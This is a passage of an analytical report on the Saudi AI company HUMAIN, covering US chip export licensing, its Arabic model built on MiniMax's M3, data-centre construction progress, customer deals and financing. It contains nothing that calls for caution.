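Some American chips have since arrived. In August 2026 AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN announced that systems using AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving HUMAIN's customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported the October 2026 expansion with Nvidia. At HUMAIN's original rate, the expansion would take about 30,000 GB300s, which together with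 AMD's systems could use up most or all of the allowance. But 50 MW of the expansion is for an unnamed American customer, which might bring its own chips and licence.

### How the UAE got ahead

HUMAIN and G42 had equal access to chips in November 2025, but by the following summer G42's access was much easier. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from group D:4 to A:5, which has much freer access to sensitive American goods. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that G42, its affiliate Core42 and American companies operating in the country, including Amazon and xAI, no longer needed licences for AI chips.

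Despite the UAE's A:5 status, BIS still requires a licence for buyers there unless the recipient is a government agency or a company on its approved list. The two Emirati AI companies on the list must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to stay on it. G42's executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies, Hancock reported.

Saudi Arabia did not have A:5 status as of September 2026. Soliman, by then at the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Hancock that HUMAIN's search for outside investors was partly a way to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". This is plausible, although HUMAIN also clearly needs the money.

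Under the Emirati terms, HUMAIN would have to get onto the approved list in its own right, because it belongs mainly to PIF and BIS does not count government-owned corporations as part of the UAE government. If BIS also asked HUMAIN to become an American company, the crown prince would have to give up control of a company he chairs and set up to serve Saudi ambitions. A minority share sale in New York would probably fall well short of that requirement.

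Amin also could not earn the status by good conduct alone. BIS justified the change for the UAE by citing the country's own export controls, its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States and its help during the American campaign against Iran. A chief executive can keep good records of where his chips are, but he has little say over national decisions like these.

### The MiniMax model

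On 3 September 2026 HUMAIN announced humain-m3, an Arabic-language model built on M3, an open-weight model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Anyone can download M3's trained parameters and run it. humain-m3 is one of several models on the HUMAIN Node platform, although Bloomberg, according to Martin, had described a HUMAIN "platform" built on M3.

HUMAIN commissioned humain-m3 and MiniMax delivered it, according to the announcement carried by GDN Online, so HUMAIN did more than download a free Chinese model and adapt it. The model has 428 billion parameters and received further training on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. Dou writes in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* that HUMAIN reported an average score of 89.37% on seven public tests of Arabic, ahead of leading models including one of OpenAI's.

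This does not break the Huawei pledge as Amin described it. He promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and humain-m3 is software from a different company.

The 2025 guidance on training probably does not apply either, though this is less clear. BIS was concerned about American chips being used to train models for Chinese companies, and here a Chinese company made a model for a Saudi one. The guidance could apply if MiniMax did the work on HUMAIN's American chips, because a Chinese developer would then have used them, but only if those involved knew of a military-intelligence or weapons use. Training on Huawei's Ascend chips would raise a different problem, because BIS warned against financing their use as well as buying them. HUMAIN's announcement did not identify the chips.

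Amin defends working with everyone by saying that HUMAIN cannot yet build a leading model alone. He told Martin that HUMAIN used about 4,000 GPUs to create Allam, its Arabic model, while OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. He said scientists with the right experience are scarce too. He wants HUMAIN to be a marketplace, "a Switzerland for open models". It works with the American company Reflection AI and the French developer Mistral. Mistral values its collaboration with HUMAIN in the hundreds of millions of euros.

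Amin also sees open weights as protection against losing access to models. When Martin asked him about the United States temporarily cutting off access to some models, he replied that open weights gave HUMAIN an answer "regardless of whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way". He has a point, because a foreign government can order a company to close an online service but can't easily recall a file that HUMAIN already holds. But HUMAIN still needs chips to run any of these models, and it needs Washington's permission to get the most advanced chips.

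The political risk is probably greater than the legal one. The Commerce Department presented its approval as a way to spread American AI technology, and Soliman argued that such sales would keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack". Ten months later HUMAIN launched an Arabic model based on a Chinese one. In *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, Liu (2026) quoted a Chinese analyst, Chen Jing, who called the deal a step from selling products to exporting technical standards. The article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper with an incentive to play up Chinese successes, but American officials could easily see the deal the same way.

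### Diversion and precedent

Critics of chip sales to the Gulf worry that someone could ship the chips on to China, or that a Chinese company could rent them over the internet. Reshipping is easier to police because inspectors can visit a building and count the chips inside. According to Wise's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, BIS has also confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. A Chinese firm therefore could not avoid the controls by opening a Saudi office.

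Renting computing power to Chinese companies was the bigger gap until BIS restricted it in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China. An operator that already has the chips must get a licence before it starts selling to such customers on that scale. Operators that were already doing so when the rule took effect have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. BIS exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use.

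The new rule requires HUMAIN, which sells most of its inference abroad, to investigate who ultimately owns its customers. BIS can also punish countries that tolerate evasion, including by tightening their access to chips, so carelessness at one data centre could reduce the whole kingdom's access. But it is easier to judge HUMAIN against a public rule than a private guarantee.

Supporters see the first approval as a precedent for supervised sales. Soliman conceded that 35,000 chips was a modest number, but thought the decision established a legal mechanism for much larger exports. The small size of the batch strengthens his argument, because if HUMAIN needs around 20 such approvals, the US government can check what happened to each batch before approving the next, and stop if it finds a problem.

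That leverage makes the arrangement risky for HUMAIN. Vivek Chilukuri warned that Saudi money counts for little without American permission, and that was still true after the first licence. Soliman, who favours the sales, pointed out that the Commerce Department set no timetable for delivery after approval, and that an AI chip is most valuable for only a short time before a better one replaces it. Even if Amin keeps all his promises, HUMAIN could finish its buildings before the chips arrive.

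## How much of the plan has been built, sold and financed?

HUMAIN has some systems in service, a few hundred megawatts under construction or contract, and about $3.3 billion in completed share and loan deals. This is a real start, but small compared with its plan for 1.9 GW by 2030. There is no public figure for how many megawatts it has running, and no sign that its first large data centres opened in the second quarter of 2026, as Amin had promised.

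### Capacity in operation

Amin may have promised more than 100 MW for the second quarter. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported up to 100 MW at each of two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, or up to 200 MW in all. HUMAIN had secured electricity for only 100 MW at the time, so 100 MW is probably the fairer target to judge him by.

HUMAIN seems to have missed both. According to Techstrong.it, it was still building the two sites at the end of August 2026, when it announced a deal with the American cloud company Together AI, and expected the sites to reach a combined 250 MW by early 2027.

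If HUMAIN meets the new date and reaches 250 MW early in 2027, it will be only a few months behind Amin's June 2025 schedule, even though it opened its first large sites late. That schedule called for 50 MW a quarter, which would have brought the total to 250 MW by the end of 2026.

HUMAIN already has some equipment working: the Groq centre in Dammam, the AMD systems that began serving customers in August 2026, and a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips that runs work for the Saudi Ministry of Commerce. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* calls the Nvidia cluster "a small operational fraction" of what HUMAIN has committed to build.

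The US licence allows 35,000 chips, which would use about 97 MW, so HUMAIN's own American GPUs in the kingdom can't be using much more than that unless Washington has privately approved others. They are probably using far less, since HUMAIN planned to start installing the chips from its October deal with Nvidia only in the last quarter of 2026. The licence also makes the 250 MW target ambiguous, because HUMAIN could finish buildings of that size by early 2027 but have permission to fill less than half of them.

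### Projects by stage

The table sorts HUMAIN's main projects by how far each has progressed. The Oxagon entry comes from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026), which differ slightly on the opening date. Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026) covers the Al-Moammar award, and MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026) covers the site that HUMAIN is developing with Center3, a subsidiary of the Saudi telecom group STC. The Al-Saad and 6 GW entries come from MEED's reports on the tender and the infrastructure award. The Nvidia entry comes from EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), and the xAI entry comes from Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center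 in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

| Stage | Project | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Groq centre, AMD systems, Nvidia cluster | No public figure | In service |
| Under construction | Riyadh and Dammam sites | 250 MW combined | Early 2027 |
| Under construction | Oxagon, with the developer DataVolt | 100 MW | Late 2027 or 2028 |
| Award made | Al-Moammar data centres | 250 MW, up from 50 MW | In phases |
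| Award made | Riyadh site with Center3 | 16.2 MW, later 50 MW | First phase takes 16 months |
| Out to tender | Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option to expand to 200 MW | No public date |
| Early contractor involvement | Campus infrastructure | 6 GW | No public date |
| Announced | Nvidia expansion | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 GPUs | From late 2026 into 2027 |
| Announced | xAI data centre | 500 MW | No public date |

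Adding up the rows would overstate the total. The Nvidia expansion consists of chips, which will presumably go into buildings listed elsewhere in the table. The same figure, 250 MW, is also given for the Al-Moammar project, the Riyadh and Dammam sites, the Together AI deal, the first phase of the Center3 partnership and a state financing plan from January 2026. Some of these are probably the same buildings under different names.

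If the Al-Moammar award is for the Riyadh and Dammam sites, HUMAIN has about 400 MW under construction or awarded, counting both phases with Center3. The Al-Saad tender would raise that to 500 MW, leaving 1.4 GW of the 2030 target not yet tendered. If the award is for other sites, the untendered amount is about 1.15 GW.

The Al-Moammar award is among the better evidence because the contractor, a listed company, disclosed it to the Saudi stock exchange on 26 August 2026. Misleading investors there would be more serious than exaggerating at a conference. However, the disclosure was of a letter of award, which typically comes before a full contract.

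Progress at Oxagon is less encouraging. In February 2025, before HUMAIN existed, DataVolt and the state development company Neom agreed on a first phase of 1.5 GW, to be operating by 2028. DataVolt and HUMAIN now expect the first 100 MW around 2028, as part of a 360 MW phase, and 1.5 GW is now the size of the whole campus. The project had already shrunk a great deal when Amin, who did not make the original promise, took it on.

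### The pace HUMAIN needs

Saudi Arabia's data centre capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to the official figures that Hancock cites. That is an increase of 399 MW across all developers in a little over four years, or under 100 MW a year. HUMAIN alone would have to add about 475 MW a year to go from near zero at the end of 2026 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2030. If it started from 250 MW, it would have to add about 410 MW a year.

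The official Saudi total may be too high. Techstrong.it put the capacity of the entire Middle East at about 400 MW at the end of 2025, so the two counts must use different definitions. If the Saudi total were lower, HUMAIN's plan would be a larger increase relative to existing capacity.

The target may also have gone up. In November 2026 Arab News reported that HUMAIN planned 3 GW by 2030, which most likely explains the 3 GW figure Amin gave without a date in September. HUMAIN would then need to add about 750 MW a year, roughly eight times the national average since 2021.

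The neighbouring UAE is a better guide to HUMAIN's future pace than a past average, because HUMAIN is only starting to build at scale. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported in December that the first two buildings of the UAE's planned 5 GW campus were complete, with a combined capacity of 200 MW. That was about 19 months after the campus was announced, a rate of roughly 125 MW a year. HUMAIN would need nearly four campuses built at that rate to reach 1.9 GW, and six to reach 3 GW. That is conceivable for a company with several sites and a lot of land, but it would have to start most of them soon.

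Some of the current work is small. Under the contract with Center3, two contractors have 16 months to build 16.2 MW for about $200 million. HUMAIN would have to finish 29 projects of that size every year to add 475 MW a year. The price is about $12.3 million per MW, slightly above the range Amin gave for the industry, though the first phase may include work that also serves the second.

### Has HUMAIN sold its capacity?

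In August 2025 Amin told Semafor that HUMAIN had sold all the capacity in its existing data centres and those under construction. In September 2026 he told Martin, "My entire capacity is sold before it's deployed." These claims matter for financing as well as publicity, because lenders want to see offtake agreements, in which customers commit to taking a set amount of capacity. It matters a lot to a lender whether such an agreement is binding or preliminary.

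The table lists the deals with named or partly identified customers for HUMAIN's larger projects.

| Customer | Capacity | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Luma AI | 100 MW | Contract to buy the full capacity, according to Amin |
| xAI | 500 MW | Framework agreement |
| Together AI | 250 MW | Share of revenue |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary framework agreement |
| Unnamed US customer | 50 MW | No contract value |
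| Reflection AI | No figure | Offtake "under exploration" |

These deals add up to as much as 950 MW, half the 2030 target. That is a lot of interest for a company less than two years old. But Luma's is the only deal in the table that anyone has publicly described as a contract to buy a fixed amount of capacity.

In November 2025, Amin said Luma AI, which makes video-generation models, had contracted to buy all 100 MW of capacity at the first site of HUMAIN's venture with AMD and Cisco, according to a Reuters article carried by LexisNexis. EnterpriseAM reported that the venture planned to begin construction in 2026 and use AMD's MI450 chips. The AMD systems that HUMAIN started running in August 2026 use MI355X chips instead, so they are probably not part of that site.

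HUMAIN also led a $900 million funding round in Luma and invested $3 billion in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, before xAI became part of SpaceX. Customers that HUMAIN has funded therefore account for 600 MW of the 950 MW. Both companies need computing power, so the demand is real, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders find Saudi data centres attractive, because some of the money they spend there may be HUMAIN's own. The xAI deal is also at an early stage. Parvathy S, in *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*, describes it as a framework agreement.

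HUMAIN's largest deal with a company it is not reported to have funded is with Together AI, which rents out computing power for open-weight models. HUMAIN was to supply 7,000 chips by November 2026 and the rest of a planned 120,000 in 2027. The full order is more than three times the number HUMAIN's first US approval allows. Techstrong.it reported that Together AI will pass part of its revenue from the chips to HUMAIN, so HUMAIN's income from the deal will depend on how much Together AI's customers use them.

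The two companies expect more than $5 billion in gross annualised revenue in the first year, according to Together AI's announcement of the deal. To earn $5 billion in a year, 120,000 chips would each have to bring in about $4.76 an hour, with no idle time. Building and equipping 250 MW would cost between $5.4 billion and $5.9 billion at the construction and chip prices HUMAIN has paid or sought elsewhere. A project that took in nearly its whole capital cost in one year would be exceptionally lucrative, so the forecast looks optimistic.

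Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, came next, with an agreement in October 2026 that covers up to half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* calls it a "preliminary framework agreement". Arab News described it as HUMAIN's first commercial milestone, although HUMAIN had called itself sold out 14 months earlier.

The Reflection AI deal is even vaguer. HUMAIN will host the American company's open-weight models, but in September 2026 the two were only exploring a purchase of computing capacity, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is more a partner than a buyer. In November 2025, Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) still described the two companies' AI Zone as "planned" and said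 HUMAIN would join a programme for companies that resell AWS services.

The 2025 claim could well have been true of a small amount of capacity. HUMAIN had inherited the Groq centre and had not disclosed how much else it owned. The claim is harder to believe for the sites then under construction, because HUMAIN did not name a buyer for a large new site until November 2025, when it named Luma.

Whether the 2026 claim is true depends on what Amin meant by "deployed". Construction at Oxagon had started by 1 September, and Nebius became the campus's first customer seven weeks later, taking at most half of the initial capacity. So HUMAIN had not sold everything it was building when he spoke to Martin. He may have meant that HUMAIN finds a customer before it switches a site on. Oxagon could still meet that standard, since it will open in late 2027 at the earliest.

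Amin's other remarks in that interview fit the narrower reading. He said he was balancing construction against "predictable revenue offtake" because investors first ask who the customer is and what the terms are. He would have less need to hold construction back if every future megawatt already had a firm buyer.

### Where the money comes from

Amin wants shareholders to provide 30% of HUMAIN's financing and outside investors and lenders 70%. He told Martin in September 2026 that HUMAIN had not yet reached that split but was getting close. The table separates money that HUMAIN has secured from money it is still seeking.

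| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aramco's purchase of 49% | About $2.6 billion in cash | Deal complete, with contributions during 2026 |
| National Infrastructure Fund loans | Up to $667 million | Signed in November 2026 |
| Blackstone, through AirTrunk | $3 billion | Committed, according to Amin |
| Rest of the infrastructure fund's framework | About $530 million | Non-binding |
| New data-centre fund | $2.5 billion | Sought |
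| Share listing | No size announced | Wanted by 2029 |

Aramco agreed in October 2025 to take a 49% stake in HUMAIN and completed the deal a year later. PIF keeps 51%. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reports that Aramco also contributed AI and digital assets. If all the cash came from Aramco, the price implies that HUMAIN is worth at least $5.3 billion, and more once those assets are counted. HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI, more than the $2.6 billion in cash in the Aramco deal.

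The signed loans from the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) amount to a little over half of the money proposed in a non-binding framework in January 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies. The framework was meant to support 250 MW of data centres, but the loan for chips covers only about 25 MW. HUMAIN has therefore used half the proposed money to equip a tenth of the proposed capacity, though the grid loan, which covers up to 1 GW, should make later sites easier to open.

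Blackstone's $3 billion is the only large sum from a foreign investor. It dates from an October 2025 partnership between HUMAIN and AirTrunk, a data-centre operator that Blackstone controls. Amin says Blackstone has committed to invest the money, but Argaam reported at the time that $3 billion was the cost of the data centres the partners would build. If the partners share that cost, Blackstone would contribute less. At $11–12 million per MW, $3 billion would pay for 250 to 270 MW of buildings, excluding chips.

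How close HUMAIN is to Amin's 30–70 split depends almost entirely on Blackstone's money. Shareholders provide about 80% of the $3.3 billion from Aramco and Infra. Adding Blackstone's full $3 billion lowers their share to about 41%, which would justify "getting close". But PIF has also paid for much of HUMAIN's growth, and including its contributions, which are not public, would raise the shareholders' share again. Infra counts as an outside lender only because it owns no shares in HUMAIN, and like PIF, it belongs to the Saudi state.

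HUMAIN would need $21–23 billion to build 1.9 GW at Amin's price per megawatt. The Aramco and Infra deals cover about 15% of that, or 29% with Blackstone, though some of the money is for chips and grid links. Building 3 GW would cost $33–36 billion.

PIF is unlikely to fill the gap alone. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF had explicitly asked its companies to draw less on its money. His firm estimates that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, assuming developers deliver only about half of the data-centre capacity they have announced. Amin is responding to the tighter budget by seeking more money from others and building as customers sign up. This is prudent, but slow sales would also slow construction.

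Amin said in October 2025 that he wanted HUMAIN to list in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. As of September 2026 the company had not announced a firm timetable or an offering size, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Davis thought a listing would bring permanent capital, audited accounts and cheaper debt, but warned that a 2029 date would put HUMAIN before investors "mid-construction, with most of its capex still ahead of it". The audited accounts would also be the first good opportunity to check how much capacity HUMAIN has sold.

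### Idle chips and scarce staff

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson has argued that Saudi Arabia could repeat China's data-centre boom, in which nearly 80% of computing power goes unused, according to Semafor's summary of her column. She thought the kingdom could avoid this by attracting the talent and software to develop its own AI applications.

HUMAIN's business is less exposed to weak Saudi demand than her comparison suggests, because almost all its customers for AI processing in 2025 were abroad. Amin's policy of matching construction to sales should also limit the number of empty buildings. The policy protects HUMAIN less where it is paid a share of revenue, as with Together AI, because it would earn nothing from chips that nobody used, even after finding a customer for them.

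Amin is trying to bring in demand and skilled people through HUMAIN's planned $10 billion venture fund. He said the fund could launch by the end of 2026 and be larger than planned. It will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. Mohammed Soliman called this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". The fund could work, but it would also add to the customers whose spending HUMAIN has helped to fund. Amin is relying partly on Reflection AI for research skills, and its staff are teaching his team to improve Allam.

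### The risk of attack

The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026 were the first military attacks to directly disrupt a major American technology company's data centres, according to Hancock. AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage. The danger to HUMAIN's sites varies, since Dammam is on the Gulf coast close to Bahrain, while Riyadh is far inland and Oxagon is on the Red Sea.

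The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, warned in August 2026 that building data centres in Saudi Arabia during a regional conflict carried serious risks, according to Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop*. Besides commercial losses, Brookings was concerned that the United States could lose some of its technological advantage and that China could gain. This concern could affect HUMAIN even if nobody attacks its buildings, because the officials who weigh it also decide on chip exports.

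HUMAIN told Bloomberg in September 2026 that it was still on schedule despite the war between the United States and Iran. Some evidence supports this: Together AI and Nebius signed up after the March strikes, and the UAE later completed its first 200 MW. Together AI's chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, had a reason to look abroad, because local opposition and moratoriums were making capacity harder to find in the United States.

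But neither deal shows that customers are willing to bear much of the war risk. Nebius has signed only a preliminary agreement. Together AI will run its service on chips that HUMAIN supplies, so HUMAIN and its lenders would probably bear most of the loss if an attack destroyed the chips.
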